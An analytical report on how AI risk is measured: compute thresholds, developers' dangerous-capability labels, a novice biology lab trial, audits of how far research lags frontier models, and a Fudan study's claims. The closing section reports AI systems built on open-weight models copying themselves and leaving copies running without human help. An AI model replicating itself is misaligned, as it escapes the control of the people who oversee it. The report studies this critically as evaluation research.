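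A general capability score can also fail to show how good a model is at the specific skills that matter for risk. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on a benchmark about images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. If ordinary skills vary this much around the general score, skill at designing a pathogen or finding software flaws may too.

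### Biological models and the 10^23 threshold

Narrow scientific models can be dangerous without being generally capable. A model trained on protein or DNA sequences may be unable to write a sentence but still be useful for designing a dangerous molecule. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery system, to look for toxic molecules, it proposed candidates in less than six hours. Pistillo and colleagues point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed very little compute compared with a leading language model.

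Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Hooker reports that when Maug and colleagues (2024) applied this threshold to existing models, one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, already exceeded it by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker sees no clear sign that these models were more dangerous than earlier ones, and suggests that the threshold may have been too low. That is plausible, but confirming it would require testing what the models can do, because training compute can establish only which models the reporting requirement covered.

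The lower threshold of 10^23 operations applies only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Hooker notes that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and spends 49% of them on biological sequences. That is about 25 times the lower threshold, but the developer would not have to report the model because only the general threshold of 10^26 would apply. A developer who trained a purely biological model with just 1.1 × 10^23 operations would have to report it. According to Hooker, Maug and colleagues found two real models, Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted to proteins, that could work with biological sequences but probably fell outside the lower threshold's scope.

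A researcher who used this threshold to select "biological models of concern" would therefore include some models because of their training data and miss others with similar abilities. Pistillo and colleagues add that outsiders may find it hard to verify how much of a model's data was biological. They also warn that such models may eventually need so little compute that a threshold is no longer practical.

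### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she wrote her essay, argues that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She says that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and that scientists can't predict when abilities will emerge well enough to justify a choice. A fixed number suits quantities with a stable distribution, such as birth weight, but the relationship between compute and performance changes quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes the same critique more briefly for policymakers.

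Some of her evidence is weaker than it first appears because it compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. She also cites a public leaderboard on which the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Part of that rise may have come from training small models on much more text, which uses more compute. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B supports her case better.

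Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. A crude proxy for risk would be a poor basis for banning a model, but they want to use it only to decide which models to examine. This answers much of the critique, but not her objection that a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as small models improve. Heim and Koessler accept that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but they see reasons to raise it too, such as evidence that models just above it are harmless.

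Hooker proposes instead examining the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with measures of performance and specific risks. This would adapt automatically and give regulators a steady workload. But it would require testing many models before deciding which ones to examine, which a first filter is meant to avoid. If risk is absolute rather than relative to other models, a percentile rule could also miss dangerous models, because it would select only the top few even if every leading model became dangerous at once.

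### A trigger for tests or a variable in a study

Whether compute is a good enough proxy depends on which errors matter, because a compute threshold can be useful for choosing which models to test but very inaccurate as a label for dangerous ones. In a hypothetical group of 200 new models, ten could give serious help with a cyberattack, and a threshold selects 40 models, including nine of those ten. A regulator who tests only those 40 has 160 fewer models to test and misses one dangerous model, which may be acceptable. A researcher who treats all 40 as dangerous is wrong about 31 of them.

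A regulator also has reason to care about the best result possible with a given amount of compute, even if most developers fall short of it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest benchmark scores that models reach at each level of pre-training compute. How far a model falls below that maximum hardly matters to a regulator deciding whether to test it, but a researcher studying what models actually do has to explain that gap too.

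Compute is also least informative for comparing models trained with similar amounts of it. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times more compute than models at the 5th, a range so wide that even a 41-fold difference in efficiency leaves a visible trend. Between the European and American thresholds, compute varies only tenfold, and differences in efficiency can easily outweigh it. Researchers therefore need test results to rank models within that range.

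Models trained with more compute tend to be newer, and they often come from richer companies with more users. If a study finds more reports of misuse for models above 10^26 FLOP, the number of users could be the reason. The researcher would have to account for users, release date, developer and safeguards before attributing the difference to capability, and testing the capability directly would still give better evidence. Studies of what training costs or which companies can afford it need such a test less, because compute is close to what they are trying to measure.

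## What does a "dangerous capability" label establish?

Several AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities directly instead of inferring them from training compute. They publish the outcome as a level, such as "High" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks) or "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A level reflects a decision about safeguards, and a developer can assign one without having found that the model has the capability in question, so the level does not by itself establish what the model can do.

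### How a model gets a level

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for a programming model, gives an example. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced and useful software flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection.

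The developer then describes the ability that would change the threat. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level means that a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. This is hard to test directly, so OpenAI uses a separate test for each skill. The model attempts professional hacking competition problems, looks for flaws in web applications using the CVE-Bench benchmark, and attacks simulated computer networks. Each test has a "canary threshold", a score used as an early warning.

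An internal Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership make the final decision after reviewing the scores together with other evidence. OpenAI calls excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. For instance, the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt the attack, and they lack the clutter of a real network, so the best route is easier to find.

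Koessler and colleagues want limits on risk to guide capability thresholds. They suggest mapping the paths from a model's abilities to harm and setting the threshold at the ability where the risk would exceed the limit. They found it unclear whether the thresholds companies had set keep risk acceptable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend adding a margin of safety because estimates of risk are so uncertain. A model can therefore cross a threshold that includes this margin without being dangerous.

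### Shown, not ruled out or assumed

A developer may assign a level because tests showed the ability, because tests could not rule it out, or because the developer assumed it as a precaution. The safeguards can be the same in all three cases, but the evidence about the model is very different.

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, became the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI gave it this rating as a precaution. The High threshold applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements together could push a model over it, even if each one looked minor.

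The test results were mixed. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about practical know-how that is rarely written down, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, it failed, as o3 had.

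Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having determined whether the model needed them. It did so under a rule that requires stronger protections when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had prepared the protections in advance because it expected one of its next models to need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

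The February 2026 rating of GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity has the most test evidence behind it. The model was OpenAI's first to pass all three canary thresholds, although it left some of the simulated attacks unsolved. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability, and again said it lacked definitive evidence.

| Model | Decision | What the developer had established |
|---|---|---|
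| Claude Opus 4 | Apply ASL-3 protections | Not yet determined whether the model needed them |
| ChatGPT agent | Treat as High in biology and chemistry | Small improvements on earlier models that were already near the threshold |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Not High in cybersecurity | Did not meet the required level of consistency |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treat as High in cybersecurity | Passed all three early-warning tests, so High could not be ruled out |

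Each of these developers had shown only that its model had narrower skills than the full ability described by the threshold. ChatGPT agent, for example, wrote correct code for a routine DNA design task in nearly every attempt. To show High capability in cybersecurity, a tester would need evidence much closer to the definition, such as a model repeatedly completing whole attacks on realistic networks while defenders try to stop it.

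The last two rows also show that a labelled model may differ little from an unlabelled one. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the hacking competition problems. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. A study that used the High label as a yes-or-no variable would put the two models in opposite categories, although they performed almost identically on two of the three tests.

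### Levels that changed their meaning

The meaning of a label can change when developers revise their policies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models both before and after safeguards, and allowed the company to release only those that rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the lower levels and allowed itself to release a "High" model if the safeguards were strong enough. Three months later, it released ChatGPT agent as High. A researcher who compared the two periods by this label would find a sharp increase in dangerous products, partly because the rule had changed.

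Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used "ASL-3" for both a class of models and the protections they required. By May 2025 the policy had separated the two, and a model that reached a certain "Capability Threshold" required the ASL-3 standard of protection. The phrase "an ASL-3 model" can therefore mean a model with a certain ability or a model with certain protections. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how the company distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one that it only treats as if it had.

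The tests used to assign a level also change. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its set of hacking problems with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower, and it had to retest two older models to allow a comparison. The human scores used for reference have changed as well. For a set of 350 virology questions, OpenAI compared its models with an "average human baseline" of 40% in July 2025 and with a "median domain expert baseline" of 22.1% in February 2026. A model that scored 30% would fall below the first baseline and above the second.

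### A trial with 153 novices

The High threshold in biology concerns help to novices, which researchers can measure by giving novices a model and observing what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no instructions.

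The goals imitated the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The three core goals were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Across the four tasks that Hong and colleagues broke into smaller steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. After seeing that so few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of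 success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a moderate hindrance, no effect or substantial help.

The trial comes close to testing the labels because it included two labelled models, but its result neither confirms nor refutes them. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start, and GPT-5 became available on 7 August, with about two weeks left. OpenAI had rated GPT-5's reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, High in biology as a precaution, in almost the same words it used for ChatGPT agent.

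One reason is statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

In the main result, four of the nine people who finished came from the model group. If language models make no difference, the probability of exactly that split is 25%. If they double the odds of finishing, it is 10.5%, and if they triple the odds, it is 4.1%. Somebody who had considered "no effect" and "doubled odds" equally likely should now give doubled odds a probability of about 30%. The same calculation for "no effect" and "tripled odds" gives tripled odds about 14%. This is evidence against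 a large effect but does not rule one out, and the pooled results for the separate tasks slightly favor the model group.

The trial also measured something different from what the threshold describes. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. They report an average over many people, whereas the experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most worried about a resourceful novice who keeps trying. Participants also made limited use of the resources they had, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

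The trial was too small to show that the ability could safely have been ruled out when OpenAI and Anthropic made their decisions, so it does not show that those decisions were wrong on their own terms. It also does not confirm that the models had the ability, because it did not find that novices with a model regularly succeed where others fail. It is evidence against reading the labels as proof that the models help novices greatly. According to the pooled estimate, an average effect of more than 2.6-fold was unlikely with the models of mid-2025.

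### Why the models helped so little

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague later reanalyzed the study to find out what had gone wrong (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). Many people had attributed the result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. The researchers, from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that involves no manual work, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them.

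The original trial recorded that, of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of them correct, and later used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate of the manual step could be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Bad advice from the models was therefore a larger obstacle, and lack of manual skill a smaller one, than the original figures suggested.

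Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, but these improvements don't show how much current models help. They are improvements in test scores on a computer-based subtask, and the researchers say that future laboratory studies could find larger effects.

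*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. If this is right, a trial that tests a demanding sequence of tasks could find no effect from a model and still miss the help that matters most.

### From a test score to help, and from help to harm

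A dangerous-capability test has construct validity if it measures the ability named in the threshold. For biology, this requires inferring from the model's score how much the model would help a person, and from that help how much actual harm would result.

A model can score very well on a test and still give people little or no help in practice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of experts on virology troubleshooting test questions in the experts' own specialities. In the laboratory trial, participants with access to o3 had a completion rate no better than the control group's.

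Part of the gap appears before any laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology tasks with or without language models. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice. On one virology test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55–61%. More than half the score can be lost when an inexperienced person has to ask the questions and judge the answers.

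The same technology appeared to multiply success by about four on a computer and by about 1.4 in a laboratory, though the laboratory estimate had a wide uncertainty interval. A paper that reports "uplift", the usual term for such help, has to state whether it means help on a computer or in a laboratory.

There is less evidence on whether a model's help leads to harm, because biological attacks are rare and no one can run a trial of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial. If it found that models made novices five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. They evidently believed that other obstacles, such as obtaining materials or wanting to cause mass death, would keep the risk from rising as much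 as novices' success. These estimates are informed opinion, and forecasters had expected completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them in the original trial, much higher than the actual rates.

### What the tester gets out of a model

A test score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out an ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better tools or further training might reveal more. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability or that nobody has yet found how to draw it out. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began to answer after a few seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of searches, and its scores on two tests fell below those of o3.

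The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. For the hacking problems, OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. A model with a 10% chance per try would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. This measure suits an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, but it would greatly overstate how often the model works the first time. OpenAI uses single attempts for CVE-Bench because it wants to measure consistency.

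Other choices raise scores, such as giving a model internet access, which may let it find an answer online instead of working it out. OpenAI reported 43% for a version of o3 on the laboratory procedure questions, just above the median expert's 42%. It later removed more questions whose answers the model could have looked up, and reported a score below the experts' median.

When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that a model that often refuses doesn't appear incapable. In one biology test, a version of GPT-5.2 declined to answer 30% of the time. If, for example, it answered 80% of the remaining questions correctly, its ordinary score would be 56%, but its score for the threshold decision would be 86%. Both scores are reasonable for their purposes, but a researcher who assumed that the label was based on the published score would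 be using the wrong number.

### Does the label belong to the model or the product?

The same model weights, the numbers that training produces, can reach users in several products with different tools and safeguards. OpenAI said it would treat the "launch" of ChatGPT agent as High. Much of the difference between this product and o3 came from its browser, its command-line access and its training in using them. GPT-5 was a family of models, and the statement about High capability in its system card referred to gpt-5-thinking. A table that lists "GPT-5: High" may therefore assign the label to a model that OpenAI did not mean.

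Safeguards make the difference more important. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI used a version without refusals to find out what the underlying model could do. Customers got a monitored version that refuses dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, so their participants may have received more help than ordinary customers would. The unprotected version is the right one to test for describing what a thief could do with stolen weights. The risk from ordinary customers depends on the protected product and how easily people can get around its protections.

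OpenAI blurs the difference between capability and risk in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, where it describes the biology rating as both "High capability" and "High risk". Strong safeguards can reduce the risk from a product without changing the capability of the model inside it. President Biden's executive order avoided this ambiguity because its broad definition applied regardless of safeguards.

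### The case for labelling before there is proof

Developers have good reasons to act on weak evidence. If a missed danger could kill many people and an unnecessary safeguard means some expense and inconvenience, it makes sense to add the safeguard even when the model probably lacks the dangerous ability. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and recommends this approach to other developers.

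Good evidence also takes so long to produce that a developer that waited for it would often have replaced the model by then. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that rigorous long-term studies don't fit the pace of commercial releases. It recommends running trials every six months and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real effects.

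This defence works only if readers know that the label is precautionary. It is sensible to set a low threshold for applying the label, but a model that meets the threshold may not be dangerous.

### How a citation turns a precaution into a finding

A single sentence can turn a classification into a claim about what a model can do. When ChatGPT agent came out, Fortune (2025) reported its High classification and wrote that "this means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI had written that it had no definitive evidence of this. A paper that cites the article for the claim that ChatGPT agent helps novices make weapons would have a source but no evidence for the claim. Company leaders can cause the same confusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported, although the company's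 announcement said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

The error grows when researchers count labels. Suppose a developer labels a model High because it sees a 30% chance that the model has a dangerous biological capability, then gives four similar successors the same label. A paper might report five models with the capability, when the expected number is 1.5. The five labels are also not independent evidence. If the models are so similar that either all of them have the capability or none does, there is a 70% chance that the correct number is zero. OpenAI did something similar when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "as we did for other models in the GPT-5 series", though it also ran new tests.

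A missing label is just as easy to misread. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex and judged that it did not reach High in cybersecurity, which is some evidence about the model. Another developer's model may have no label because nobody tested it, or because the company has no such levels. A data set that records both models as "not dangerous" fails to distinguish a test result from missing data.

A paper can avoid most of this by reporting the label as a company's decision. "OpenAI has treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology since July 2025, as a precaution" is accurate, and it is enough for a study of how companies apply their safety policies. A study of what models can do needs the test scores, the version tested, the number of attempts and the human comparison. It cannot use labels to rank developers by how dangerous their models are, because developers may apply the same label at different levels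 of certainty. If one company labels a model at a 10% chance of a dangerous ability and another waits until 60%, and each has an identical model with a 30% chance, only the more cautious company would label its model, which would then look more dangerous.

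## Do papers about frontier AI test frontier models?

Papers that test a few models often state their conclusions about "AI" or "language models" in general. Readers will naturally apply these conclusions to the best models they know of, which most of the papers did not test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of published evaluations and found that only about one in six included the most capable model available at the time.

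The audit covers papers that evaluate language models, whether or not they use the word "frontier". It measures how far this research lags behind the best models, but not how often papers that claim to study frontier AI test frontier models.

### How far behind is the typical paper?

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "Llama", and found 112,303. They then used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers.

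They scored each paper by the best model it tested, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and compared that model with the best one available to the public on the date of the test:

gap = ECI of the best available model − ECI of the best model in the paper.

Measuring the gap from each paper's tested model closest to the frontier favors papers that tested several models, because their conclusions may rest mainly on a weaker one. Using the tested model furthest behind the frontier instead would raise the median gap from 10.45 points to 14.01.

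The median gap of 10.45 points is for the 12,668 papers whose models had an ECI score. The middle half of the gaps ran from 1.12 to 16.72 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, and a company's new major generation typically scores about 12 points higher than its previous one. The gap was zero for 2,174 papers (17%). By field, the median ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

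The gap between the best available model and the models tested in papers grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). Over roughly the same period, the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year, so the models tested in papers improved by about 8.4 points a year, or about two-thirds as fast.

The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 for 2025 and later. The 2023 figure is exactly the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and many papers that year tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was already available. The gap probably shrank in 2024 because researchers switched to GPT-4 before much better models had appeared.

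The audit counts only the best model as frontier. The Frontier Model Forum's definition is less strict because it compares a model with those in wide use a year earlier. If progress is 12.5 points a year, the median gap of 10.45 points on the day of the test is about ten months of progress, so the median paper's model might still have met the Forum's definition then. By the publication date, the median gap was nearer 15 points, or 14 months, and the model probably no longer qualified. This conversion is rough because progress comes in jumps, but it shows that whether a paper tested a frontier model can depend on the definition and the date.

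### How much the result depends on assumptions

Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse reported when the models were tested. For about 94% of the papers with a score, they had to assume a test date. They chose 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. This assumption has a large effect on the results.

| Assumed delay from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year (ECI points) |
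|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

A longer delay makes the gap smaller because it compares the tested model with an earlier and weaker frontier.

The 746 papers that stated a test date and had a usable score had a median gap of only 3.52 points, and at least a quarter of them had no gap. The other papers' tests may have taken place much earlier than assumed, which would make the headline figure too high, or researchers who record their dates may also choose better models. The audit can't separate these explanations. Papers with dates also aren't representative of all fields, since 28% of medical papers gave a date but only 5% of programming papers did. The typical gap could therefore be as small as three or four points.

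A second assumption concerns the 1,897 papers whose main model was given only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. If every unversioned mention of ChatGPT instead meant the best model the product offered at the time, the overall median would fall to 2.21 points. That figure is too low, since many researchers presumably used the free version. But the original assumption errs in the other direction. In the 189 of these papers whose full text named the actual model, it had overstated the gap in 119 and understated it in none. Correcting those 189 papers left the overall median at 10.45 points.

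The direction of the gap is unsurprising, because a paper can't test a model better than the best one available. Apart from errors in dates and labels, the gap has to be zero or positive. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their statistical test for a positive gap was almost certain to succeed. They also compared tested models with better models from the same family. A positive result was guaranteed in that comparison, because it included only papers whose tested model had a better model in its family. The median gap there was 12.63 points, but moving GPT-4's release date by one day reduces it to 8.54.

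The trend is more informative, because nothing in the study's design prevented the gap from shrinking. The gap grew under every assumed delay, and also when either of two other measures of capability replaced the ECI.

Even an accurate measure of how far a paper's models were behind the frontier would not show that its conclusion is wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. They did not rerun any experiments with newer models, but they did check whether papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier. That pattern would have suggested that old models were making AI look worse than it is. The difference was −0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20, so they found no clear sign of this across the literature.

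### Measuring the lag in days

A smaller audit uses neither the capability index nor the assumed test dates. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 papers published between July 2025 and July 2026 and counted the days from the release of the newest model in each paper to the paper's publication. The median was 281 days, and the middle half of the papers fell between 75 and 478 days. In 35 of the papers, at least one tested model already had a public successor from the same family.

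The models in journal articles had a median age of 395 days, compared with 56 days for those in preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. *Frontier Lag* found a similar difference, with a median gap of 12.63 points in journals and 2.91 in preprints. But three of Iacono's preprints, which appeared on the same day in July 2026, used models that were between 455 and 722 days old.

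The 40 papers can't show how common the problem is. Iacono picked them by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, coded them alone, and does not present them as a representative sample. But he published his coding for every paper, so readers can check it.

A model's age is also different from its distance to the frontier. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, but Opus is more capable. An old model can also be the best available if nobody has released a better one. The two audits therefore can't confirm each other's numbers, though both found that journal articles especially tend to describe models that developers have already replaced.

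Medical research shows the same pattern on a larger scale. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records from the PubMed database. The average time from a model's release to a study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023. Researchers limited the increase by switching to newer models. If they had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

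A finding can still be current even if the model it tested is old. Iacono distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", his term for how well a conclusion holds up after the models change. A ranking of the best models can become obsolete with the next release, while a finding about why students trust a chatbot may last for years.

### Conclusions about "AI"

To estimate how common class-level claims are, Gringras and Salahshoor had the DeepSeek model classify the conclusion of each abstract as a statement about the tested models or about language models as a class. It put about 42% in the second group. When they compared its answers with labels agreed for 231 papers that both of them had coded, they found that it missed about a quarter of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. If *p* is the true share, the model should therefore report about

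0.75*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*).

Setting this equal to 0.42 gives a *p* of about 0.53. Their fuller calculation gives 52.5%, with an interval from 47.3% to 57.9%.

The estimate also depends on human judgement about what counts as a general claim. It is 50.2% using one coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's. The odds that an abstract makes a class-level claim rose by about 23% a year while the gap was growing.

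A claim about a whole class of models may still be justified. Researchers who tested a dozen leading models from several developers have much better grounds for one than those who tested a single cheap model, but the audit counts both the same way. Papers that combine several problems are more worrying. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers made a general claim without a human comparison, tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, and either used only basic settings or left out important settings.

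Readers can't easily judge how widely a paper's conclusions apply when it omits the model's settings. Users can often switch a reasoning model's extended reasoning on or off, but only 2.2% of the abstracts that reported tests of such models said whether it was on. Among the full texts, 21.2% did. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to close these gaps.

### A paper with "frontier" in its title

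In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems could copy themselves and leave the copy running without human help. They built the systems on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both open-weight models.

The paper's text contradicts its title. Pan and colleagues write that the two models have "lower capability than the frontier models including GPT-o1 and Gemini 1.0", which are from OpenAI and Google, and rank more than ten places lower on average on a programming benchmark. Yet when the researchers describe further trials with the same two models, they refer to "the frontier AI model".

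These models would also have fallen below the main legal thresholds. By the usual formula, training took about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3.1 70B and 7.9 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5 72B. Both figures are below the European threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of the American one.

Pan and colleagues give o1 and Gemini 1.0 as examples of frontier models, but they tested neither. A looser definition could still justify the title, since both models they tested were less than six months old and might qualify on some benchmarks under the Frontier Model Forum's one-year rule.

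A title that said the models were behind the frontier might have been more alarming. If such models can copy themselves, anyone who can download and run them already has access to that ability, and rules for a few leading developers would not contain it. A reader who saw only the word "frontier" could conclude that those rules would be enough.

The March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, dropped "frontier" from its title. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems, of which 11 replicated themselves. The new title correctly describes the kind of system they tested, but it is still a claim about the whole class, and the other 21 systems did not replicate themselves.

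### When does a result carry over to stronger models?

Pan and colleagues treat the weakness of their models as a reason for more concern. OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported little risk of self-replication. If weaker models can already do it, those reports look doubtful. The argument depends on an inference that Pan and colleagues leave mostly implicit:

1. Completing the task takes a certain level of general ability.
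2. A weaker model completed it, so that level is no higher than the weaker model's.
3. A stronger model has more general ability, so it can complete the task too.

The follow-up provides some support for the first step. Pan and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Every successful model scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark. But most of the models tested were open-weight and ranked well below o1, so applying the trend to o1 requires extrapolation.

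The inference can fail if the task depends on a special skill. Ho and colleagues found that general scores predict particular abilities imperfectly. A model trained heavily for one task may beat a generally stronger model at that task.

A stronger model may also refuse to copy itself. Neither of the two models in the first study ever refused, and Pan and colleagues suspect that the models' developers had not trained them to. A developer could train a more capable model to refuse. That model would still be able to copy itself, but a study of how it behaves in ordinary use would get a different result.

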